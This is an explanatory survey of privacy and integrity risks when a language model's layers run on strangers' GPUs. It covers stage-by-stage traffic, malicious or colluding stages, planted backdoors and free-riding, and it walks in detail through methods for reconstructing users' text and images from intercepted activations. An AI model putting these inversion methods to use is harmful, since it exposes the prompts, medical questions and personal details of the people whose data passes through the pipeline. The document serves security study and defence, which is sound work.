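# Security and privacy when a neural network's layers are split across untrusted machines

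## How a model is split by layers, and what each machine holds and sees

Large neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, often do not fit in the memory of a single graphics processor (GPU). They can be split into blocks of consecutive layers, with each block running on a different machine that passes its results to the next. A block and the machine or machines that run it are together called a stage. Inside a data centre, one company owns every machine, so splitting the network raises few trust concerns. Since 2022, however, several projects have run stages over ordinary internet connections on GPUs that belong to volunteers or paid strangers. The owner of such a GPU can read the numbers that arrive, copy the layers stored there and send false numbers onward. The possible harm depends on what the stage holds and receives.

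### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, give the example of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, in which the phrase "It is in the spirit" becomes 1026, 318, 287, 262, 4437. An embedding layer then uses a lookup table to replace each token number with a vector, a list of numbers whose fixed length is called the model's width. The width is 1,280 in the GPT-2 that Luo, Yu and Xiao describe and 4,096 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

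The vectors then pass through the layers. Each layer multiplies them by large matrices, whose entries are the model's weights, also called parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer has an attention part, which mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each vector separately. The layer outputs one vector per token, of the same width as before. These output vectors are called activations, and they change with the input. Only tokens 1 to *i* affect the vector at position *i*.

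After the last layer, an output head (one more matrix) converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each computation from tokens to scores is called a forward pass.

### One training batch through four stages

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, write the divided model as a composition of functions:

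F = f_p ∘ … ∘ f_1

Here p is the number of stages, and f_1 acts first. The input tokens are x, and the activations that stage s outputs are h_s. With four stages, h_1 = f_1(x), h_2 = f_2(h_1), h_3 = f_3(h_2), and the prediction is f_4(h_3). Splitting the model changes only where each function runs, not the result.

Training adds a backward pass. The last stage compares the model's predictions with the correct next tokens and computes the loss, L, a single number that measures the error. Training then needs to know, for every weight, how a small change would alter the loss. The chain rule of calculus lets each stage work out its own share from one message, the activation gradients g_s = ∂L/∂h_s. These tell stage s how its output should change to reduce the error, and they have the same shape as h_s. From g_s and its stored input, stage s computes two things:

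- the gradient for its own weights θ_s, which is (∂h_s/∂θ_s)ᵀ g_s and which it uses to update those weights;
- the message for the stage before it, g_(s−1) = (∂h_s/∂h_(s−1))ᵀ g_s.

For one batch of training text, the traffic looks like this.

| Stage | Stores | Receives | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Embedding layer, first block of layers | Training text as tokens; later g_1 from stage 2 | h_1 to stage 2 |
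| 2 | Second block, a copy of h_1 | h_1 from stage 1; later g_2 from stage 3 | h_2 to stage 3; later g_1 to stage 1 |
| 3 | Third block, a copy of h_2 | h_2 from stage 2; later g_3 from stage 4 | h_3 to stage 4; later g_2 to stage 2 |
| 4 | Last block, output head, a copy of h_3 | h_3 from stage 3; the correct next tokens | g_3 to stage 3; the loss |

Pluralis Research, a company that trains language models over the internet, has a working network that closely follows the same plan. It calls the first stage the head, the last the tail and those between them bodies. According to Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, a head machine draws text from its assigned share of the training data, and each machine sends its activations directly to a machine it selects in the next stage. The tail computes the loss, reports it to the head and starts the backward pass. To save memory, the other stages keep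 only their input and rerun their forward pass when the activation gradients arrive. Weight gradients are never sent between stages. A body machine has information only about its own stage and a list of the machines in the next.

The first and last stages handle the text itself. Stage 1 takes it as input, and stage 4 needs it because in next-token training the correct answers are the same text shifted by one position. Many papers therefore assume that these two stages are honest. The middle stages receive only vectors, which for each training batch are activations in the forward pass and gradients in the backward pass. During inference there is no backward pass, so a middle stage receives only activations. It also stores some intermediate attention results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

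### How much data crosses a boundary

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers, which can be split into four stages of eight. The eight layers in each stage hold about 1.7 billion weights, or 3.5 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The embedding layer adds roughly half a billion weights to stage 1, and the output head adds as many to stage 4.

Each token has a vector of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, so a 1,000-token prompt sends 1,000 × 4,096 × 2 = 8,192,000 bytes of activations, or about 8 MB, across each of the three boundaries. In training, activation gradients of the same size travel back. When the model generates its answer, each further token sends one more vector, about 8 KB, across every boundary.

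As plain English text, the same prompt would take up around 4 kilobytes. The activations sent to the next stage are some two thousand times larger, so they have ample room to carry the whole prompt. Whether anyone can recover the prompt from them can be determined only by experiment.

The size of each transfer determines whether the arrangement is practical. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin considers a 7.5-billion-parameter model with the same width and number of layers, but with about 4,000 tokens and four bytes per number. Each transfer is 67 MB and takes about 5 seconds on a 100-megabit connection, so a forward pass with 32 transfers takes nearly three minutes. Pluralis restricts the activations to a small subspace, which cuts the traffic about a hundredfold. This doesn't hide the activations from the next machine, because that machine rebuilds them in full before it computes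 anything.

### Pipeline, tensor and data parallelism

Splitting by layers is one of three common ways to divide a model's work among machines, and the method determines what an untrusted machine holds.

Under data parallelism, every machine holds a complete copy of the weights and processes different training examples. The machines then average their weight gradients or updates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* notes that most training over the internet has worked this way, with Pluralis as a notable exception. Every participant therefore gets the complete weights, which is a security concern, and needs hardware that can fit the whole model. *Orion-100B*, by Steffen Cruz of Macrocosmos, a company that splits models by layers, compares the hardware costs. A participant in Covenant-72B, a large data-parallel run, needed eight top-end GPUs at about $50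 an hour, while a single GPU at $1.25 an hour could hold one stage of Cruz's pipeline.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across all the machines. Each machine holds a slice of every matrix, and the machines add up their partial results as they go. In the standard scheme for a transformer, they do this twice per layer, or 64 times in one forward pass of the Llama model, compared with only three transfers in the four-stage pipeline. This is practical over the fast links inside a data centre but not over home connections.

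Tensor parallelism would also protect privacy poorly. After each exchange, a worker has the full activations of that layer, so it sees the prompt at every depth. This includes the vectors straight from the embedding layer, which anyone with the dictionary can turn back into tokens. The worker does not, however, hold a complete copy of any layer's matrices. A pipeline stage, by contrast, holds all the weights of a few layers and sees only those layers' activations.

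Training across strangers' machines usually combines pipeline and data parallelism. Several machines, called replicas, hold the same stage and process different batches, so training continues if one disconnects. The replicas of a stage synchronise their weights with each other. In Pluralis' network, they average 5% of their weights every five local training steps, so averaging all the weights takes 20 exchanges.

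### Curious stages, malicious stages and collusion

A curious stage does its assigned work correctly, but its owner tries to learn from the data that passes through it. Researchers call this adversary honest-but-curious, semi-honest or passive. Luo and colleagues define it as an adversary that does not alter the model's computation and uses only the activations it receives. Checking the stage's output cannot expose it, because the output is correct.

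A malicious stage departs from its assigned computation. Its owner may want to ruin a training run or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Another motive, which Dolatabadi and colleagues list as free-riding, is to collect the reward or the finished model while doing little or none of the work.

Collusion means that the owners of several stages share what they hold or coordinate what they do. One person running several machines under different names can do the same. Papers use the word for different situations. For theft of weights, it matters whether the colluders' blocks together make up the whole model. In the experiments of Dolatabadi and colleagues, collusion means that the attackers all attack at the same time, which makes them harder to tell from the honest majority.

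Papers also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Luo and colleagues assume the attacker knows only the parts of the model it hosts. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, assume the attacker knows the entire framework and most details of the training. If a model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download them, the attacker knows every layer regardless of what the paper assumes.

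Three things are at risk from these adversaries:

- **The data.** This means the prompts or training examples of the data owner, the party whose text passes through the pipeline. A curious stage is enough to threaten it. So is the server in split learning, an older two-party arrangement in which a client trains the first layers and a server the rest.
- **The weights.** Each stage has its own block by design, so the live issue is whether somebody can obtain the others.
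- **The correctness of the result.** Only a malicious stage threatens this, by spoiling the model during training or the answer during use.

Correctness is at stake in every case, but a model with open weights has no weights to steal, and a run on public web text has no private training data to leak.

### Why defences for data parallelism do not carry over

A Byzantine participant is one that may behave in any way at all. There is a large literature on protecting data-parallel training against such participants, and nearly all of it concerns the step that averages the machines' gradients. Suppose ten machines hold identical weights and each computes a weight gradient from its own random sample of the data. The ten gradients are noisy estimates of the same quantity, so a coordinator can compare them and discount outliers. Krum, a rule from 2017, keeps the gradient that lies closest to its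 nearest neighbours. Other rules take a median or limit how far any one gradient can shift the average.

Lu and colleagues explain why this does not transfer to a pipeline. One obstacle is what they call a "lack of comparable values". Many projects have the resources for only one pipeline, so stage 3 receives one set of activations from one machine and has nothing to compare it with. More pipelines would provide comparisons but require more machines, and each pipeline would still process different text. The activations for a recipe and a legal contract should differ, and activations vary with the data more than weight gradients do. Stage 3 also cannot replace a suspicious message with the average of what the other replicas sent, because that average would not correspond to any text.

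The other obstacle is that each stage depends entirely on the one before it. Lu and colleagues give the crude example of a malicious stage that sends only zeros. An honest next stage has no reliable way to check whether the zeros are genuine, so it computes on them and passes the damage along. Real tampering would be subtler, and Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that a small corruption can grow through later layers and become visible only several stages downstream, where a check may flag an honest machine. A pipeline also has more places to tamper. A data-parallel worker sends its gradient once per training step, whereas a four-stage pipeline makes six exchanges for every batch.

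Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with several replicas per stage, some of which sent outdated activations. Comparing each machine's output with the current average of its stage caught every attacker, but only 23% of the flagged machines were malicious, and training ended at a loss of 6.25. When they used a running average of past steps, every flagged machine was malicious and the loss was 3.83, about the same as in an undisturbed run. The experiment covers one type of attack on a small model, but it suggests that "no comparable values" is too strong once replicas exist, because their outputs can be compared, although the average from a single step is a poor reference.

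Replicas of the same stage still average their weights or weight gradients, and a malicious replica can corrupt that average just as it could under plain data parallelism. Older defences such as Krum apply to this averaging, but they do not check what passes from one stage to the next.

### Networks that run layers on strangers' machines

**Petals** lets people use and fine-tune large open-weights models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, on a network of volunteers' GPUs. The user's own machine turns the text into vectors, and volunteers' machines run the layers. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) say in *Petals* that machines serving the first layers can recover the input tokens, which they call an important limitation. They also warn that a server might return wrong results to influence other people's outputs or to earn rewards without doing the calculations. A later paper,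 *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), repeats both warnings and proposes that a few validator machines periodically visit the servers and issue the reward points.

An older introduction to the Petals software tells users, "Please do not use the public swarm to process sensitive data," and warns that volunteers could recover inputs and outputs or modify them maliciously. The Petals package page recommends a private network of trusted people for sensitive data. The page offers version 2.2.0.post1, part of a series that dates from September 2023, so in 2026 Petals is best regarded as an influential design that has had no new packaged release for three years.

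**SWARM**, a 2023 method by Max Ryabinin and colleagues, splits a model's layers across machines for training, as Petals does for running a model. It sends each batch along a partly random route through whichever replicas are available, so that training can continue despite slow and unreliable machines. It was designed to handle accidental failures rather than attacks, and Dolatabadi and colleagues note that its machines exchange activations and activation gradients without any verification. Both of the main pipeline networks active in 2026 borrow from it.

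One of them is Pluralis' system, **Agora**. *What is Agora?*, by Pluralis, lists three public runs: a 7.5-billion-parameter model in September 2025, an 8-billion-parameter one in May 2026 and a 13-billion-parameter one in September 2026, which was a systems test. The May run is the most substantial. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer GPUs that joined and left at will, helped train the model on 500 billion tokens of public web text over 40 days. However, the contributors' share of the work may have been modest. At one point in that run, Pluralis' live dashboard attributed 92% of the computing power to Pluralis and 8% to contributors. A single reading is weak evidence of the average share, but it shows that an open run doesn't necessarily depend on strangers.

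Agora has little protection against malicious stages. Its predecessor used what Snewin calls a "weak form of verification", which checks that participants run the right code but not the numbers they produce. Pluralis' *Overview*, in a version that predates the September 2026 run, lists defence against hostile participants as future work, "not yet implemented", although Pluralis researchers have published such a defence in *SENTINEL*. Its checks run on the coordinating machines, called trainers, that relayed all traffic between stages. The September run replaced those relays with direct transfers between machines, so the checks would now have to run elsewhere.

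The other network is **IOTA**, which Macrocosmos runs on Bittensor, a blockchain system that pays participants in tokens. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes an orchestrator that spreads the layers over participants' machines, and validators that continually measure how much each participant contributes, which determines their pay. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9 IOTA* presents the design as suited to "adversarial and trustless environments".

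Cruz recounts that IOTA's first public test, in June 2025, used a 15-billion-parameter model in five stages and "fell over almost immediately" because of overload and adversarial attacks. The team switched to a model a tenth of that size and ran more than 700 controlled experiments. In 2026 it scaled up to Orion-100B, a 100-billion-parameter model in 16 stages with three replicas each, and trained it for about two days on 48 rented GPUs in five American data centres. That run is evidence about speed and cost, but not yet about how such a pipeline performs when some of its stages are hostile. Cruz lists contributions from untrusted machines among the steps still to come, though a smaller IOTA network, Train at Home, is already open to anyone.

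## Reading a user's prompt from the activations

A middle stage receives a vector of a few thousand numbers for each token instead of text. Its owner can reconstruct the prompt from these vectors without disturbing the computation. Researchers call this inversion and have done it in three main ways: testing candidate tokens one at a time, adjusting an invented input until it produces the observed activations, and training a classifier to predict the token behind each vector. These methods also apply to the model's answer, because the vectors for its tokens pass through the same stages.

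### Why different prompts give different activations

Inversion can succeed only if different prompts produce different activations, which is not obvious. Several operations inside a transformer individually discard information. Normalisation, for instance, rescales every vector to a standard size, so a vector and its double come out almost identical. After 32 layers of such operations, one might expect some pairs of prompts to collide, producing exactly the same activations.

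Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for practically any trained model they do not. The theorem covers transformers of the usual chatbot kind, in which a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length must be finite. The components must be real-analytic, which roughly means smooth enough for a power series to describe them near every point. The starting weights must come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must take a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Write r(s; θ) for the final activation of the last token in prompt s under weights θ. Then, with probability one,

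if s ≠ s′, then r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ).

Mathematicians call a function with this property injective.

The proof fixes two prompts and looks at the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide exactly where h is zero. Because h is real-analytic, it is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on paper has no area. A single choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by making the last position attend almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. So random starting weights have zero probability of producing a collision. Training keeps that probability at zero because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but, except on another set with no volume, cannot flatten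 it. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

The theorem is about the last layer, but it also holds for layers in the middle of a pipeline. If two prompts had identical activations at layer 16, every later layer would produce identical outputs for both, so their activations would also match at layer 32, the last layer. By the theorem they differ there, so they must already differ at layer 16.

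The result depends on the inputs being real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that the same models are not strictly invertible. If the inputs are arbitrary vectors instead of token embeddings, quite different inputs can lead to nearly the same output. This is a problem for an attacker who searches among arbitrary vectors, but not for one who tests only real tokens.

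The theorem gives no minimum distance between the activations of different prompts, so the difference could be too small for a computer to register. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured the distances. They compared 100,000 prompts in about 5 billion pairs, counting any pair closer than 0.000001 as a collision, and found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after layer 1, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. They also found none after rounding the weights to four or eight bits, which breaks the smoothness that the proof relies on. A designer could still force collisions by giving two tokens the same embedding, but ordinary training does not do this.

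### Matching one token at a time

A prompt has a unique set of activations, but this does not make the prompt easy to find. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000⁵⁰ possible prompts of 50 tokens, or about 10²⁵⁵, which is far too many to try.

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) get around this in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* by using the order in which a language model processes tokens. The first vector depends only on the first token, so an attacker can identify that token before working on the rest.

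1. Run every token in the vocabulary, on its own, through the layers that come before the stage. The token whose activation matches the first observed vector is the first token of the prompt.
2. Put that token in front of every token in the vocabulary and run these two-token sequences through the same layers. The sequence whose second vector matches the second observed vector gives the second token.
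3. Carry on in the same way to the end of the prompt.

Suppose the vocabulary is just a, b and c, and the prompt is "ab". The attacker tries a, b and c and finds that a matches, then tries aa, ab and ac and finds that ab matches. This takes at most six trials, compared with up to nine for a search over all two-letter prompts. The saving grows quickly with length, because a prompt of N tokens from a vocabulary of V takes at most V × N trials instead of Vᴺ. For 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is at most 6.4 million trials, and about half that on average.

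Thomas and colleagues cut this further by using a language model to rank the likely next tokens, so that the attacker tries those first. The attacker then finds the right token after about 100 candidates on average, or roughly 5,000 trials for the 50-token prompt. Ranking the tokens and caching some earlier results reduced the time for such a prompt from many hours to about two minutes.

In practice the match is never exact, because GPUs add numbers in varying orders and round differently, so the same prompt gives slightly different activations on different machines. The attacker accepts a candidate when the summed absolute difference between the activations falls below a threshold, and takes the closest candidate if none does. Thomas and colleagues tuned the threshold on 50 prompts, then tested the attack on 1,000 others at six layers between 1 and 26. The test prompts came from web pages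 newer than the models' training data and were cut to at most 50 tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, the attack recovered every prompt perfectly at every layer tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered every prompt perfectly up to layer 16, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26.

The few failures came from the shortcut. An odd line break, a hyphen or an accidental repetition such as "the price price was high" could make the ranking model put a wrong token ahead of the right one, and the wrong token then met the threshold first. In most of these cases the right token was closer, so searching the whole vocabulary would have found it.

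To test a candidate, the attacker must run all the layers before its own stage, so it needs their weights. An attacker running layers 9 to 16 of a Llama model does not receive layers 1 to 8 from the network, but can download them because the model has open weights. *Hidden No More* (Thomas et al., 2025), the conference version of the work, reports that the attack also works on shuffled activations and on activations with added noise.

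Nikolaou and colleagues built a similar attack, SIPIT, which chooses its next candidate by following the gradient of the mismatch instead of by how likely each word is. On GPT-2 Small, a model of about 100 million parameters, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took 3,890 seconds. Ten of the prompts were strings of random tokens, which matters because a language model is little help in guessing passwords and account numbers. SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits, after testing about 0.2% of the vocabulary. They call activations "the prompt in disguise" and argue that a system that stores or transmits them should have the same data-protection duties as one that handles the text.

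### Optimising toward the observed activations

An attacker with the earlier layers' weights can also try to recover all the tokens at once. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) start with an input of one zero vector per position. They run it through the earlier layers, measure how far the result is from the observed activations, and use a backward pass to find how to change each input vector to reduce that distance. They repeat this for up to 50,000 steps, changing only the input and not the model's weights, then replace each input vector with the token whose embedding points in the most similar direction.

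This works well when the stage is near the start of the model. For deeper stages, the gradients grow enormously as they pass back through the layers. Dong and colleagues measured gradients of around 10¹² at layer 8, which push the input vectors far from any real token. Their method for deeper layers, Token Basis Selection, restricts how the vectors can move by writing each one as a weighted sum of fixed, mutually perpendicular directions taken from the model's embedding table and adjusting only the weights, within bounds. For Llama-3-8B this leaves about 4,000 numbers to find per token. An older method used a separate number for every vocabulary entry, more than 120,000 per token, and recovered nothing even from layer 2.

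Dong and colleagues compared the methods on the 32-layer Llama-2-7B, using 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens each. They report the share of prompts each method recovered exactly and a token F1 score. Token F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of recovered tokens that belong to the prompt with the share of the prompt's tokens that the method recovered.

| Layer | Method | Token F1 | Exact prompts |
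|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Free input vectors | 88 | 53% |
| 8 | Free input vectors | 88 | 6% |
| 8 | Token Basis Selection | 83 | 48% |
| 16 | Token Basis Selection | 69 | 32% |
| 24 | Token Basis Selection | 75 | 27% |
| 32 | Token Basis Selection | 56 | 4% |

These figures are much worse than those for matching, but Dong and colleagues tested far longer prompts than anyone else. They took the 25 longest prompts from each of four collections of medical and coding questions and attacked the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. Using small steps and an angle-based distance, they achieved an average F1 of about 97 or 98 on the two medical collections. They recovered a 4,112-token medical consultation with an F1 of 86.88.

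The attack recovered none of the long Llama prompts without an error. It typically confused words with similar embeddings, such as "boyfriend" and "friend", and it also inserted stray fragments of other languages or code. A reader could usually still learn what was wrong with the patient. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B leaked more, with 50% to 64% of long coding prompts recovered exactly, depending on the collection. Dong and colleagues suspect that an extra term in Qwen's attention layers is the cause, but they did not test this. In their one comparison of model sizes, the attack reached an F1 of 88 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 79 on the 8-billion-parameter one under the same settings, though it took seven times as long and ten times the memory on the larger model.

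In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also recovered prompts from the activations that one participant sends to the next, using their own two-stage method.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) combines optimisation with matching. The attack recovers tokens in order, finding each one by optimising a single vector and then testing the real tokens nearest to it. Słowikowski and Majewski tested it on the last layer of GPT-2 Small with ten-token prompts. With 1,000 optimisation steps and up to 2,000 nearby tokens to test, it recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. Doubling the steps and testing up to 10,000 tokens raised this to 97.5%. Most failures involved short, common grammatical words, whose embeddings are close together. The attack almost always recovered content words.

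When Słowikowski and Majewski compared their own method with SIPIT, SIPIT recovered 100% of the prompts and was at least 27 times faster. Their method is more useful for detecting errors. After choosing a token, the attacker runs it through the model and measures how far its activation is from the observed one. This difference stays around 10⁻¹¹ while every token is right. After a wrong token it jumps and keeps growing, until the differences for correct and incorrect recoveries are about ten orders of magnitude apart. The attacker can therefore tell whether the recovered text is right, and where the first mistake is, without seeing the original. Dong and colleagues had listed the missing original as an obstacle to checking, but it isn't one for an attacker who has the weights.

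### Training a classifier on tokens

Some pipelines run models whose weights are private. Luo and colleagues designed their attacks for this case, in which the attacker, like any ordinary participant, has only its own stage and the right to send prompts. By sending its own prompts, the attacker collects pairs of known tokens and the vectors they produce at its stage.

The attack rests on an observation about two sentences, "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" and the same sentence with "cat". They differ only in the fourth token. In principle, every vector from the fourth onward could change. After layer 1, however, Luo and colleagues found a large difference at position 4 and only small ones afterwards. A vector mostly reflects its own token, and the earlier text merely nudges it:

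e_i = g(t_i) + ε(t_1, …, t_(i−1))

Here e_i is the activation at position i, t_i is the token there, and the ε term is small compared with g. The vectors for each token, such as "the" or "which", therefore form a separate cluster, and the attacker can train a small six-layer network to identify which cluster a vector belongs to. The network classifies each vector separately, so a mistake on one token does not spread to the next and the length of the prompt makes no difference.

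The attack's success depends on how many tokens the attacker can send and whether it knows what kind of text its victims write. Luo and colleagues tested three attackers. The table gives the share of tokens each recovered from Phi-3.5, a 32-layer Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The prices are what Google and OpenAI would have charged for the same number of input tokens in December 2024, though a volunteer network such as Petals does not charge by the token.

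| Attacker | Tokens sent | Price | Entering layer 2 | Entering layer 18 | After layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has text like the victims' | 2.4 million | $3–6 | over 90% | over 90% | over 90% |
| Has other text | 73 million | $91–183 | 97% | 84% | 81% |
| Has no text, larger budget | 513,024 | $0.64–1.28 | nearly 100% | 60% | 31% |
| Has no text, smallest budget | 32,064 | $0.04–0.08 | 92% | 40% | 14% |

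An attacker who trains on a different kind of text from the user's prompts may miss tokens that never appeared in training. A classifier trained on Wikipedia recovered 98% of the tokens in other Wikipedia text at layer 32 of GPT-2, but only 61% in a set of reading-comprehension questions, because about a quarter of the tokens there were missing from its training data. Luo and colleagues fixed this by placing each missing token after random text, at a random position, 256 times, which accounts for the 73 million tokens. The accuracies in that row were measured on prompts with names, dates and other personal details inserted.

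The attacker with no text and the smallest budget sends each vocabulary entry only once, in random order. It labels the victims' vectors that are clearly closest to one known example, then trains a classifier on the enlarged set. For each token still missing, a small language model chooses among five candidates. On Wikipedia text, the attack works well near the start of the model and poorly near the end. Luo and colleagues consider 40% of tokens enough to convey the main ideas of a prompt, so even this attacker learns something from the middle of the model for a few cents.

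Token accuracy is a better guide to the privacy risk than similarity of meaning. The classifier recovered the date "07 November 1960" in one test prompt from the activations after the last layer of Llama-3.2. An older method that reconstructs whole sentences produced a fluent question on the same subject but gave the date as January 1, 2020.

Dong and colleagues also attacked models with unknown weights by training a translation model to turn activations into text. On short prompts of the kind it was trained on, it reached an F1 of 97. Against the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it scored 91 on long mental-health questions but only 60 on programming questions, which its training on general conversations had not prepared it for.

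An easier attack is also possible because many private models are adapted from open ones. The attacker identifies the open model and uses its weights, slightly adjusted, as a stand-in for the private model's. In tests, identification worked almost perfectly, but the optimisation attack then did badly, with F1 scores between 15 and 43 on a medical adaptation of Llama-3 and on Llama-3.1. At least for optimisation, approximately correct weights are much less useful than correct ones.

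### Why some attacks weaken with depth and others do not

From the early to the late layers, recovery falls from 100% to 99.7% of prompts for matching, from 53% to 4% for optimisation, and from 92% to 14% of tokens for the classifier that needs the least compute. These rates cannot all measure how much of the prompt remains in the activations. They differ because the attackers have different knowledge and search methods.

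The matching attacker knows the weights and uses them only in the forward direction. It runs each candidate through the same layers as the prompt and checks whether the activations match, so it doesn't have to invert the layers, even when there are 26 of them. In Nikolaou and colleagues' measurements, the distance between the closest prompts typically grew with depth, which should make a match easier to recognise. Activations also tend to get larger in later layers, so the raw distances probably overstate the gain. SIPIT took only slightly longer at the last layer than at the first.

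The optimising attacker knows the same weights but must follow gradients back through the layers, and every extra layer makes those gradients less reliable. The 4% at layer 32 reflects a failed search. Dong and colleagues also ran two older attacks on those 479 prompts. One uses only the model's next-token scores and recovered 25% of the prompts exactly; the other uses only the text of the answer and recovered 16%. Anyone with the last layer's activations and an open model's output head can calculate the scores, so the activations must contain at least as much information about the prompt as the scores do. The older attacks did, however, benefit from training on similar prompts. The F1 scores also suggest a problem with the search, because they are higher at layer 24 than at layer 16. If the layers were gradually losing information about the prompt, the scores would only fall.

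An attacker who trains a classifier does not know the weights and has to learn from examples what the earlier layers do. In the early layers, each vector depends mostly on its own token, so vectors for the same token form a cluster. Later layers mix in more of the context, and the clusters spread and overlap, as Luo and colleagues show by plotting the vectors in two dimensions. In the full space, which has 3,072 dimensions for Phi-3.5, a classifier with enough examples can still tell the clusters apart. That is why the attacker with 2.4 million suitable tokens stays above 90% at every layer while the one with 32,064 tokens does not.

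If a model's weights are open, an attacker's late position in the pipeline gives the user no meaningful protection. If the model is private, a late position raises the cost of the attack from cents to dollars at the prices above, and it may defeat an attacker who can send only a few prompts. A network that lets anyone send prompts freely does not impose that limit.

### Images

Many current models accept pictures as well as text. An image encoder turns patches of the picture into vectors, which enter the language model's layers alongside the vectors for the words. Token matching does not work on the image vectors, because a text position has only 128,000 possible tokens to try, while a patch of pixels has no such short list of possible values. Nikolaou and colleagues leave extending their theorem to these models as an open problem.

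Luo, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks*, attacked four families of such models: Gemma 3, Phi 4 Multimodal, Qwen 2.5 VL and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters. As in the classifier attack on text, the attacker knows only the parts of the model it hosts. It sends its own inputs, in this case pictures, and learns from the results.

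The attacker first has to find which activations belong to the image. Models mark the start and end of an image with special tokens, whose activations hardly change with the surrounding content. The attacker learns to recognize these activations by running its own prompts, then takes everything between them. This method located all the image vectors in three of the four model families at every layer tested, and 92% to 93% of them at the last layer of Llama 4 Scout.

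Luo, Chang and colleagues then reconstruct the picture in two ways. The pixel-level attack relies on each vector mainly describing its own part of the picture. A small network turns each vector back into a patch, at two resolutions, and other networks join the patches and clean up the result. The attack works best on early layers, because later ones spread each patch's information over many vectors. On one set of photographs, the average pixel error for the smallest Gemma 3 was about 50% higher at the last layer than a quarter of the way through the model. Models leak more when they divide a picture more finely. Enlarging the same small pictures so that Qwen 2.5 VL used 324 vectors instead of 4 cut the error in reconstructions from the vectors entering its language model by almost half. Larger versions of Gemma 3, with wider vectors, also gave clearer reconstructions.

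The other attack targets the picture's content. It condenses all the image vectors into a summary of that content and uses the summary to steer a diffusion model, the type of system behind most image generators. The results are plausible at every layer of every model. They usually show the right sort of subject but not the right shapes or arrangement, and the diffusion model fills in details from its own training. An attacker may learn from such a picture that the user sent a photograph of a face, but it is poor evidence of whose face it was.

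Both attacks work less well when the pictures the attacker trained on differ greatly from the victim's. Both also produce pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels. A photographed letter would be illegible at that size, but a face or a scene might be recognizable.

### Inferring the prompt from the answer

The machine at the end of the pipeline may see the answer itself. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who knows the model's weights and tries to reconstruct the prompt from one answer alone.

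To recover a prompt from the model's answer, Ye and colleagues train an encoder that converts the answer into vectors. They feed these vectors to the unchanged language model in place of a prompt's embeddings, so that the model writes out the original prompt. They first train the encoder to give similar vectors for different answers to the same prompt, and then to produce vectors from which the model writes the right prompt. Giving the answer itself back to the model and treating its output as the prompt hardly works.

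The task is hard. Across eight collections of user prompts answered by Llama-2-7B, no comparison method recovered more than about 4% of prompts exactly or scored above 35 on BLEU, which measures overlapping runs of words on a scale from 0 to 100. The new method beat the comparison methods by an average of 4.77 BLEU points across these collections and one of system prompts, the hidden instructions that developers give a model.

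An answer generally reveals the topic of a prompt but seldom its wording, because many different prompts can produce the same answer and the injectivity theorem does not cover generated text. In most pipelines the last stage also receives the activations for the whole prompt, so its owner has little reason to infer the prompt from the answer. This method matters more for someone who obtains only the answer, or for a system that hides the activations but leaves the answer readable.

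### Prompt length, model size and weights

Most of the exact recoveries involve short texts of up to 50 tokens for Thomas and colleagues, 10 or 20 for SIPIT, and 10 for Słowikowski and Majewski. Thomas and colleagues report similar results in a small trial with more than 200 tokens. Matching works in principle on longer prompts, but an early mistake can disrupt the recovery of everything after it, and longer prompts take more time. At two minutes for 50 tokens, the 4,112-token medical prompt would take nearly three hours, even if later tokens took no longer than early ones.

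However, the owner of a stage can store all the activations and decide later which users' prompts are worth recovering, so the attack doesn't have to keep up with the traffic. A 1,000-token prompt produces about 8 MB of activations, so a one-terabyte disk can store the activations for about 120,000 prompts of that length.

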